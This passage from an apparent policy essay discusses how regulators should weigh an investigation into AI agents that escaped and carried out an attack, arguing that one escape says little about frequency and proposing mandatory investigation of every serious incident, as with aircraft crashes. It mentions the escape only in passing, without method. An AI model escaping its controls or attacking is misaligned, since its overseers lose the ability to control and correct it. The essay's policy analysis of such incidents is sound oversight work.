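The investigation is much weaker evidence on other points. One escape shows that escapes are possible but is weak evidence of how often they happen, since nobody investigates the weeks when nothing goes wrong. The evaluators also had limited access, so their claims about why the agents behaved as they did are less certain than the fact that the attack happened. OpenAI shouldn't be able to cite the investigation as proof that its new safeguards work, and could reasonably be required to register a test of them instead.

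Excluding these findings would also weaken the case for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, which relies heavily on the assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI. If lawmakers could consider only registered studies, they would have to ignore both assessments and wait for a trial that companies have little reason to organise.

Regulators can reduce selection without ignoring accidents. Charnock and colleagues recommend that serious incidents trigger targeted investigations, on terms agreed beforehand. A regulator could go further and publish a rule that defines a serious incident, requires an investigation of every one, and lists the records that investigators must receive. American accident investigators already work somewhat like this after aircraft crashes. They don't know in advance what they will find, but the airline doesn't choose which crashes they investigate.
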